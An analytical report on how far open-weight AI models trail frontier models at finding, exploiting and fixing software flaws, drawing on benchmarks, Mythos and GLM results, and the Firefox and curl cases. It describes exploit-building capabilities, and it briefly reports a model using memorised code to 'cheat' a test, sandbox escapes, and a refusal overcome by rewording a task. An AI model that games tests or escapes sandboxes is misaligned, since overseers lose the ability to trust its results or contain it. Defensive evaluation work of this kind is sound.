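GLM-5.3 was also still well behind the newest closed model that Z.ai compared it with, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen report for Reuters, put the two almost level on CyberGym, at 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 for Mythos 5, but GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 for Mythos 5. In a separate timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours raised the weaker model's total by 24 per cent and the stronger model's by 36 per cent. On this test,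 a defender could not have caught up by running its model longer, because an attacker with the same extra time would have pulled further ahead.

### Why the estimates differ

The table gives the lags in months. For CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's test, the lag is the time between the release dates of the matched models.

| Open-weight model | Tester | What the test covered | Months behind |
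|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Narrow security tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | A long attack | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | All skills | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow security tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | A long attack | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Security | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All skills | About 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | Building exploits | About 4 |
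| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Security | 6 to 7 |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months even though the same institute tested the same model. Anthropic's result is based on building exploits, where GLM-5.3 improved most over its predecessor, while Epoch's index combines several kinds of security tests.

The estimate also depends on the date one counts back from. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Counting back from Epoch's publication in October gives March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two estimates then roughly agree. A company may also announce an open-weight model before anyone can download it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety tests with selected partners, according to *GLM-5.3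 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so a hospital that wants to run the model on its own computers has to count from the date the weights became available.

Testers also differ in how many attempts they allow. On ExploitBench, CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16. Japan's AI Safety Institute allowed one attempt and gave it 8.34, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

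These differences are too large for a single figure to be reliable. For a defender who installs the best open-weight model on its release day, a reasonable range for the lag in security is 4 to 7 months. The lag should be longer for long attacks, and should grow with each month the defender waits to upgrade.

### Unreleased models make the gap larger

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that testers could examine. *GLM-5.3*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better internal models than their Chinese rivals. It also says the US companies often take months to release a model, while the Chinese companies use that time to keep improving theirs. The published lag therefore understates how far open-weight models are behind the best models in existence.

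Suppose a company finishes its models four months before it releases them, and a newspaper's model is six months behind the best released models. Against an attacker inside the company, the newspaper is ten months behind. Unreleased models also add to the gap when the attacker is a state that trains its models in secret, but outsiders then have no release dates to count from.

A criminal who only rents a public model may have a smaller advantage over defenders than the test scores indicate. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards before testing them, to measure the most the models could do. The public versions refuse some of that work.

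A published gap can also go out of date when a new frontier model is released. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, with better results at finding flaws. The release widens the difference in skill between GLM-5.3 and the best model an attacker could have, though it doesn't change which older model GLM-5.3 matched in October.

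### The harness can hide or recover skill

In its first test by Japan's AI Safety Institute, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below the 2.80 the institute had measured for GLM-5.2. In 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 never called the tool that graded its work, so even a working exploit would have scored nothing. The institute then changed three settings in the harness, which controlled whether the model used its reasoning mode and whether it could see its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it can't tell which one mattered.

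A hospital that installed GLM-5.3 with the first settings would have concluded that the newer model was worse than the old one. Better settings removed most of that apparent weakness. Attackers can improve their setups too, so a defender gains on them only if its own setup was worse than theirs. The institute also warns against treating a low score as proof that an open-weight model is harmless, because attackers can change its tools and instructions until it performs better.

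### Tests that hide the gap

A model's general ranking may mislead a defender about its security skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's overall ability to a US model from December 2025 but its security skill to one from February 2026, so its general score made it look about two months further behind than it was in security. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's estimate of V4-Pro's overall lag, which is three months longer than AISI's estimate for narrow security tasks. A general ranking can also make a model look less far behind than it is in security. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability, less than the six to seven months it later found for GLM-5.3 in security.

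Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, may be one reason for such differences. A US official accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests that it could explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. The accusation is unproven, and open-weight models can make large gains in security within months, as GLM-5.3 did.

A test also hides the gap when it becomes too easy. Epoch AI explains that models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, which concealed how much better Mythos Preview was at building exploits. Newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, are harder and show a large difference. CyberGym may now have the same problem as the older tests. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GLM-5.3 all have reported scores between 83 and 85 per cent on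 it, although GLM-5.3 is far behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. So the similar CyberGym scores are weak evidence that a defender using GLM-5.3 would find as many flaws as an attacker using Mythos 5.

Models may also have memorised the code in a test. To test GLM-5.3, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model used code memorised in training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can find the flaw by comparing the two versions. Irregular saw closed models do this too, so the effect on the gap is unclear. But any defender should expect a model to do worse on private code than on famous programs. The newspaper's own system for receiving tips, for instance, has no public original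 to memorise.

### Attack scores do not measure defence

Nearly all these tests measure how well a model attacks, but a defender also needs a model that can notice an intruder in a million harmless events, write a fix that doesn't break the program, and work out which machines an intruder has touched. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so it can't show how well a model attacks or protects an actively defended network. A model that is seven months behind on a long attack may not be seven months behind at defensive jobs. The gap could be smaller because many of these jobs are short and repetitive, or larger if the model's developer never trained it for them.

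A defender can measure part of this gap directly. The hospital could remove the patient data from records of past intrusions, then give the records to its own model and to a rented frontier model, with the same tools and budget. If both find the same intruders and raise about as many false alarms, the lag in months matters little for that job. If the frontier model finds intruders that the hospital's model misses on every run, the hospital should plan for intruders that its own model won't detect.

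## Testing whether stronger models find flaws that weaker ones miss

A defender with a weaker model needs to know which flaws in its software only a stronger model can find. For the invented newspaper, the attacker's chance of success depended more on how often the newspaper's model found the hard flaws than on how many passes the model made. Most of the real evidence on that rate comes from a dispute that began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had found thousands of serious flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. Within days, one security company reported that cheap public models could recognise the same flaws, and another soon reported that they could not find them. The two companies disagreed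 mostly because they had set their models different tasks.

### Four tasks in one

Finding a flaw in a large program takes at least four kinds of work. The model has to search the code for places worth a closer look. When it reaches the flawed function (a short stretch of code that does one job), it has to recognise what is wrong. It has to reject false positives, because plenty of safe code looks dangerous. And it has to prove that an attacker could use the flaw, since many bugs do no harm. The search alone can be enormous. The kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system has about 7.5 million lines of code, and one of the flaws in the dispute is in a function of fewer than 60 lines.

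*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic had the model carry out every step of a search for software flaws. The model first ranked a program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then took one file each, starting with the most promising, and could run the program to test their guesses. A final copy checked each report and threw out the trivial ones. On the operating system OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the best-known flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

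Most of the later tests used two flaws that Anthropic had described. The FreeBSD flaw was 17 years old and could give an outsider full control of a machine. Recognising it means noticing that a function copies incoming data into a fixed-size space without checking that the data fit, which is a very common kind of mistake. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and could let an outsider crash a machine. Its three parts do harm only together, which is why antirez used it to argue that more runs can't replace a better model. A missing check lets in a number so extreme that the arithmetic overflows, and two comparisons that should exclude each other both come out true.

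### How much of the search the testers did themselves

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes flaws, so it gains if customers believe the choice of model matters little. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder Fort reports giving eight small or cheap models only the FreeBSD function and an explanation of where the function's data came from. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. On the OpenBSD function, only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain of reasoning, and Kimi K2 got part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

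Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, left more of the search to the models. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight runs per flaw. The FreeBSD flaw was the main finding in only 2 of the 40 runs, both by GPT-5.4. The OpenBSD flaw was the main finding in one run, by Qwen 3.6-plus, which described it only in part.

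Results improved sharply when Semgrep gave the models just the flawed function. Four of the five models then recognised the FreeBSD flaw in 31 of 32 runs. On the OpenBSD flaw, four models usually found two of the three parts of the reasoning, but all three parts appeared in only 4 of the 40 runs. In one of those, DeepSeek R1 still concluded that the code was safe. The models nearly always missed the part about the overflow. A penetration tester points out in the forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that AISLE's prompt had told its models to consider overflow. Fort acknowledges that such hints make the results an upper limit on what the models would achieve alone, but argues that a good harness would supply much of the same context.

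Vidoc Security, which also sells a product that finds flaws, built a harness of this kind from public tools. According to Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first read a file and divided it into parts. A separate copy then examined each part, looking at the rest of the program as needed. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each had three runs per flaw, and both found the FreeBSD flaw every time. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 found it in none.

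AISLE responded to the complaint about isolated functions with a second test, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. AISLE's simple scanner has a cheap model write a briefing on each file, use it to look for flaws, and then review its own findings several times. Six models each scanned the full 1,653-line FreeBSD file three times, and they found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs.

| Tester | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
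|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep | The whole file | 2 of 40 runs | 1 of 40 runs, in part |
| Semgrep | The function | 31 of 32 runs (four models) | 4 of 40 runs in full |
| Vidoc | A file that the model split up | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| AISLE's scanner | The whole file, with a briefing | 13 of 18 runs | No result reported |

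The testers scored answers differently, so small differences between rows mean little. The large ones come mainly from how the harness, the software around the model, narrowed the search. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three of Vidoc's. A defender using that model might have found this flaw reliably or not at all, depending on the harness. But GPT-5.4 failed with the harness that worked for Opus 4.6, so a harness doesn't remove every difference between models.

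Vidoc's harder cases show that a weaker model can also find the right code but misidentify the flaw. wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections, had a flaw that let it accept a kind of signature that did not suit the key. In the best run, the model pointed to the right place and reported a missing check, but described it as a check on the length of some data. A defender who repaired only what the model had described could have left the real flaw in place. Both models also only partly identified a flaw in the video software FFmpeg.

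None of these tests gave Mythos Preview the same task under the same conditions, so they can't show how far ahead of the cheaper models it was. They also started with flaws that Mythos Preview had already found, so they could easily miss flaws that only the cheaper models would find. Starting with known flaws also removed most of the search. Even in its whole-file test, Semgrep told the models which of the kernel's thousands of files to read and that the file contained a flaw.

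### Rejecting false positives

A model that flags every function as dangerous will find every flaw, but people would still have to check every function. AISLE first tested only the flawed versions of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD functions. After a reader, Chase Brower, found that GPT-OSS-20b still flagged the corrected FreeBSD function, Fort ran seven models on both versions. Every run on the flawed version found the flaw, but 13 of 19 runs on the corrected version raised a false alarm. Only GPT-OSS-120b got all three of its runs on the corrected version right. The most common mistake was to argue that a length could be negative, although the code stored it in a form that can't hold negative numbers.

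At that rate, searching a thousand functions, one of them flawed, would produce about 680 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the corrected functions in the test still looked much like the flawed ones and the prompt asked about security flaws.

Larger models are not always better at judging whether code is safe. Fort also tried more than 25 models on a short program that appears to pass a user's input to a database but discards it. GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified the program as safe, while the larger GPT-OSS-120b and several more expensive closed models did not. Fort first ran the test in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 has since passed it. The program comes from a public collection that was probably in the models' training data.

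Having models review their own findings removes many false alarms. When Fort's scanner included this step, 17 of 18 runs on the corrected file raised no alarm about the old flaw. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised that false alarm in all three earlier runs, raised it in none of three. The review also threw out some true findings. GPT-OSS-20b found the real flaw in two of three runs, down from three of three, though it also had a much longer file to read. Fort counted only alarms about this one flaw, so the figures don't show how many other false alarms the scanner raised.

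The web infrastructure company Cloudflare uses a stricter version of this review. For its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company ran Mythos Preview and other models on more than fifty of its own code repositories. After one agent reports a flaw, a second agent with a different prompt and model tries to disprove it and can't report flaws of its own. Cloudflare found that this works much better than telling a single agent to be careful. It also found that Mythos Preview hedged less than earlier models and gave clearer steps for reproducing a flaw, so staff needed less time to decide what to fix. Cloudflare sells protection for web applications, and it gives no counts of false alarms for any model.

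For some flaws, a tool can confirm whether a model's finding is real. Carlini and colleagues used a program that detects when software misuses memory, and they report that all 112 bugs Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser were real. A weaker model can use the same tool. But the tool doesn't help with a flaw like the one in wolfSSL, where the software runs normally but accepts something it shouldn't, so a defender should expect more false alarms and more missed flaws of that kind.

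### Proving that a flaw matters

The models differed most clearly on the last of the four tasks. When Cloudflare ran other frontier models through the harness it used for Mythos Preview, they found a fair number of the same bugs, but they typically described an interesting bug well and then stopped without showing whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack and test whether it worked.

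Stronger models also do better in tests with fixed conditions. ExploitGym gives a model a known flaw, the source code and two hours to turn the flaw into a working exploit. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws, and Opus 4.6 on 15. The task didn't include finding the flaws, so this tenfold difference doesn't mean that Mythos Preview finds ten times as many.

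Anthropic's test on open-source software measures finding and proving flaws together. Each model had one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand programs, and Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also gained complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 gained complete control of none. On these figures, the stronger model was about twice as good at causing crashes and far better at turning them into attacks. However, Anthropic was testing its own models, and it counted only flaws that crash a program. It also gave each model the same number of runs rather than the same budget. Fort estimated at the time that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so a defender might have been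 able to buy several Opus runs for the price of one Mythos run.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the public evidence in June 2026. It found a clear jump in the ability to build exploits but could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The number of serious published flaws at 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

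Even a defender who never needs to attack anything is worse off if its model is weak at proving that flaws can be exploited, because that proof helps it decide what to fix first. A hospital's model might find three bugs in its patient portal and rate each as minor. If the attacker's model finds that the three can be combined to break into the portal, the attacker can get in through flaws the hospital already knew about. A defender with a weaker model should therefore be less willing to postpone minor repairs, though this adds to its backlog of flaws to fix.

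### Firefox and curl

In two well-known programs, people had already searched with weaker models before Mythos Preview arrived. The results look like opposites.

Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 after a scan with Opus 4.6. In Firefox 150, it fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's announcement, as reported in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

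The roughly twelvefold increase from 22 bugs to 271 may not be due to Mythos Preview alone, because the two searches were different. The 22 bugs came from work with Anthropic. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the company then built its own harness on its existing testing system. The harness could write and run test cases, and many copies of the model searched different files at once. Mozilla first used Opus 4.6 in the harness and found what it called an impressive number of unknown flaws, then switched to Mythos Preview. By the time it found the 271 bugs, Mozilla had a stronger model, a better harness and more experience using it.

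Mozilla reports that the new model improved every stage of the process, but it did not run Opus 4.6 again over the same code with the same effort. A commenter on LWN's *Firefox* (2026) criticized this and asked for both models to start from the same version. Another reader wondered how many wrong reports Mozilla had to discard to reach its count of 271. By Mozilla's account, roughly 37 of the 423 security bugs it fixed in April still came from other models in the same harness, and a similar number came from older methods such as fuzzing. Nobody outside Mozilla knows how much of the search each model did.

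curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had already used tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, which led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of these repaired published vulnerabilities. Then, in May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl for him. Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that the scan claimed five confirmed vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, with low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives among them. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing.

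Later searches found more flaws, so the low count is unlikely to mean that weaker tools had already found nearly everything. AISLE (2026) reports that a wave of research followed Stenberg's post and that curl's next release fixed a record 18 published vulnerabilities, six of which AISLE had found. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's security tool returned an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, writes that AISLE then sent in 29 reports and that within days the curl team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all with low severity. This account comes from a company promoting its product, but Stenberg had published the empty results beforehand, and curl's own team judged the reports. Stenberg confirms in *A curl audit by Aisle* that by October, AISLE's engineers had found 35 published vulnerabilities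 in about a year, more than any other group or person.

In the most recent result, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl in November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that the team accepted five, all with low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and another report was wrong and suggested a fix that would have created the flaw it described. Anthropic does not state which model the service uses, so the result can't be used to rate a particular model. The five accepted reports show that curl still had flaws about ten weeks after the strongest tools had found none, although some may have been in newer code.

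Several differences prevent a direct comparison between curl and Firefox. curl has about 176,000 lines of code, and its developers have rewritten the average line about four times. Firefox is far larger, and it has to run code from any website a user visits. Mozilla's harness let the model run tests to check each suspected flaw, whereas the May scan of curl relied on reading the source code. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repairs, while Stenberg received one report from a single scan that someone else had directed.

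The two projects also count vulnerabilities differently. Mozilla rates a bug as high in severity if it causes certain kinds of memory error, without checking whether an attack would work. The curl team considers how likely a bug is to harm anyone, and during 2026 it raised the bar for calling a bug a vulnerability. Some bugs that Mozilla would count might therefore be ordinary bugs to curl, so neither Mozilla's count of 271 nor curl's count of one measures what a stronger model adds. The more useful lesson from curl for defenders is that an empty report isn't evidence that the code is clean, even when it comes from one of the strongest models.

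### Can many cheap runs replace a stronger model?

AISLE argues that a weak model that reads everything can find more than a strong one that has to choose where to look. To test this, Fort ran the scanner over about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model OpenAI then offered. The scan took ten hours. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of the newly found bugs, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. When Fort later gave the file with the older bug to six models, each found it in at least two of three runs. The FreeBSD scan, a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on six models cost less than $100 in total.

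This shows that cheap models can find real flaws that earlier reviews missed, but not that they find most of them. Fort also tried the scanner on flaws that AISLE had discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The scanner reliably found only a handful, and some of the others were not found by any model. Fort expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex logical flaws.

People also have to check what the model reports. The FreeBSD scan produced hundreds of candidates, even after the scanner's own review, and AISLE examined only the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg writes that assessing one report takes hours to days. Suppose a cheap model costs $100 to run and produces 300 reports, of which ten are real, and a frontier model costs $10,000 and produces 20 reports, of which ten are real. If each report costs $100 to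 check, finding and confirming ten flaws costs $30,100 with the cheap model and $12,000 with the frontier model. The result would be different for flaws that a test can confirm automatically, since nobody would have to read the false reports.

More runs help only if each run has some chance of finding the flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that the hacker LiveOverflow found small models can catch the same flaws as large ones when they get several tries, but he did not count false positives. In the Windows test described earlier, open-weight models found far fewer bugs than the best model on equal budgets, which is strong evidence against relying on repetition alone.

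Using several different models works better than relying on one. In Semgrep's whole-file test, Opus 4.6 mentioned the flawed FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs but never the OpenBSD one. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the FreeBSD function in one of eight runs and the OpenBSD one in all eight. A defender who ran each model once on each file would very probably have seen both functions mentioned. But the models almost always listed them below a wrong finding, so the defender would have had to read past the first item.

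Using a mix of models is less reliable for rejecting false alarms. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b wrongly reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD function in every run. A vote among these three, or among all seven models that Fort tested, would have confirmed the false alarm. A better check is to make the reviewer run the code, or to use a model that has done well on corrected code before.

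The case for a good harness is the strongest of the three. Vidoc's result for Opus 4.6 supports it, and so does AISLE's record on curl. AISLE also counts three published FreeBSD flaws for itself and three for Anthropic in the same release cycle. Yet these successes don't show that a weak model is enough. AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, alongside skilled people. Attackers can build harnesses too, and Cloudflare and Mozilla, which each used a harness with several models, both found that the stronger model did more with it. A harness therefore helps a defender with a weaker model most when the attacker has a worse one, or when the defender knows things about its system that outsiders don't, such as which parts handle data from strangers.

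These methods probably let a defender with a weaker model find most flaws of familiar kinds, such as the one in FreeBSD. They are less likely to help with flaws that need several linked steps of reasoning. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports a similarly mixed verdict from the security company XBOW, which found Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites from source code alone, but thought GPT-5.5 probably the better choice for most uses because it cost less.

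### A fair test

To learn what a stronger model adds, testers should give it and a weaker model the same version of a program, with no repairs between the two tests. The program should be one neither model could have seen in training. Some of its files should contain known flaws, others the same code after repair, and others no known flaw. Testers should not tell the models which files are which, or even that there is a flaw to find.

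Both models need the same tools and instructions. A harness built for one model may hold the other back, as the wrong settings did to GLM-5.3, so testers should add a second round that gives each model the best setup they can build for it. They should also compare the models twice, once with the same number of runs and once with the same total cost, including the time people spend checking reports.

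The program's maintainers should judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them, and count every false positive. ExploitBench shows how to automate part of the judging. It runs each exploit on the flawed and the repaired version, and repeats the harder checks with a different memory layout so that a lucky guess doesn't pass. Testers should record refusals separately from failures, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have found the flaw. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview sometimes refused a task and then accepted the same task when it was reworded.

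The results should show which flaws each model found, as well as how many. Suppose the defender's model and the attacker's model each find 50 flaws. If they are the same 50, the defender can fix everything the attacker would use. If only ten are the same, the attacker still has 40 that the defender's model missed. The totals for Firefox and curl don't show which case is closer to the truth, because nobody published the overlap between models that had searched the same version with equal effort.

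A fair test also needs many more runs than any of the companies used. A model that finds a flaw in 31 per cent of runs still has about a one in twenty chance of missing it eight times in a row, so Semgrep's eight failures don't prove that Opus 4.6 could never find the OpenBSD flaw in the whole file. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model finds a flaw in less than 2 per cent of runs, testers would need 149 straight failures.

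The newspaper could afford a small version of this test on its own system for receiving tips. It could pay for one thorough scan by a frontier model, confirm the flaws it finds, and then have its own model search the original code 20 times without hints. If its model misses a flaw in all 20 runs, its chance of finding that flaw in a single run is probably below 14 per cent. The newspaper should then run its model on the repaired code to see how many of its alarms are false.

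## Fixing flaws before a stronger attacker uses them

A defender who finds a flaw before the attacker does still has to get it fixed in time. When many organisations use the software, this usually takes five steps. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, who confirm it and decide how serious it is. Someone writes and tests a fix. The maintainers publish the fix, usually with an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. Finally, every organisation that runs the software has to install the new version.

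### From finding to fix

Stronger models have made finding flaws much faster, but the later steps haven't kept up. Anthropic (2026) counts what has happened to the flaws its models found in open-source software. These are the figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
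| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fix released | 629 |

People set the pace at almost every stage. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. It has confirmed some flaws that it hasn't had time to report. To move faster, it sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because they had asked for everything. That shifts the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

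VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, judges the results more harshly. It uses Anthropic's public ledger, which marks only 217 flaws as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 have gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between 8 September and 2 November, total findings grew by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

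The German news site KIberblick compared the two counts, and its *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 629 includes every fix maintainers have released, even if they never answered the report. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find in their own products and repair quietly. The comparison is also a little unfair to the maintainers, since more than half of the ledger's entries appeared after 8 September and many of the fixes may still be on their way. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump in duplicate entries from 2 to 1,670 is therefore not evidence that other people are finding the flaws while the reports wait, although VulnCheck takes it as a sign of that. Even on the higher count, seven out of eight reported flaws had no fix.

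Better reports would help maintainers more than a larger number of reports. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent, so a maintainer can't rely on the model's ratings to decide what to fix first. KIberblick also runs its own small search for flaws. It has reported 120 in 15 projects, after checking each one and attaching reproducible proof, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. The site is promoting its own service, and the sample is tiny, but a defender with a weak model could check and document flaws in the same way.

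An overload of reports can also make flaws public before they are fixed. Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly, because so many reports were arriving. Attackers can now read those reports before a fix exists.

Stronger models can draft fixes within minutes, but the drafts aren't reliable. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complex flaws. A fix counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Few fixes met that standard. Some fixed only part of the vulnerable code, and others added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. Models probably do better on simpler flaws, but for hard ones a project still needs engineers who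 know the code.

Installing the fix is the step where the defender's model matters least, because staff have to test the update, restart machines and sometimes take a service offline. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that many medical and industrial devices have fixed maintenance windows or run software that only the manufacturer can change. A hospital with the best model would still have to wait for its scanner's manufacturer to release an update, and then for a time when the scanner isn't needed.

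### How many flaws attackers use

Far more vulnerabilities have been published in 2026 than in any earlier year. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), while another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The share that attackers are known to exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a similar share for flaws that AI helped to find, of which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 per cent.

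The share has held steady at 1.4 per cent while the total has doubled, so the number of flaws has also doubled, from roughly 670 to 1,400. The estimate is rough. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, does not divide one count by the other, because part of the growth comes from more organisations being able to issue CVE numbers.

The low share does mean that a defender with few staff can leave most flaws for later, if it can tell which ones attackers will use. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends choosing by evidence of exploitation, which systems are exposed and the harm to the business, rather than by severity scores alone. This works best against criminals who attack many victims with the same flaw, since somebody notices and warns the rest. It works less well against an attacker with an exclusive model and a few chosen targets, who could use a flaw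 for months before anyone adds it to a list of exploited flaws.

Predictions based on human attackers may also be out of date. Xiao and colleagues tested 21 Windows flaws, 14 of which Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Anthropic's Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and used one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely" to take full control of the machine.

### How a fix helps the attacker

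Open-source developers usually publish repaired code days or weeks before they release the version that contains it, so even users who update at once face a patch gap.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could use this gap to build an attack unaided (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only what an outsider could have known when each version of Firefox came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each in computing costs. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

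The $1,000 price excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials. A criminal group would have to do some of this too, though it could spread the cost over many attacks. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome the same way, and failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

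To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, the model had to combine a flaw revealed by a published fix with a second flaw that nobody had made public, because the browser's other protections still blocked access to the file. Epoch told Mozilla about the second flaw, which a real attacker would have kept secret. Mozilla repaired it on 27 October, which should make later attacks of this kind harder.

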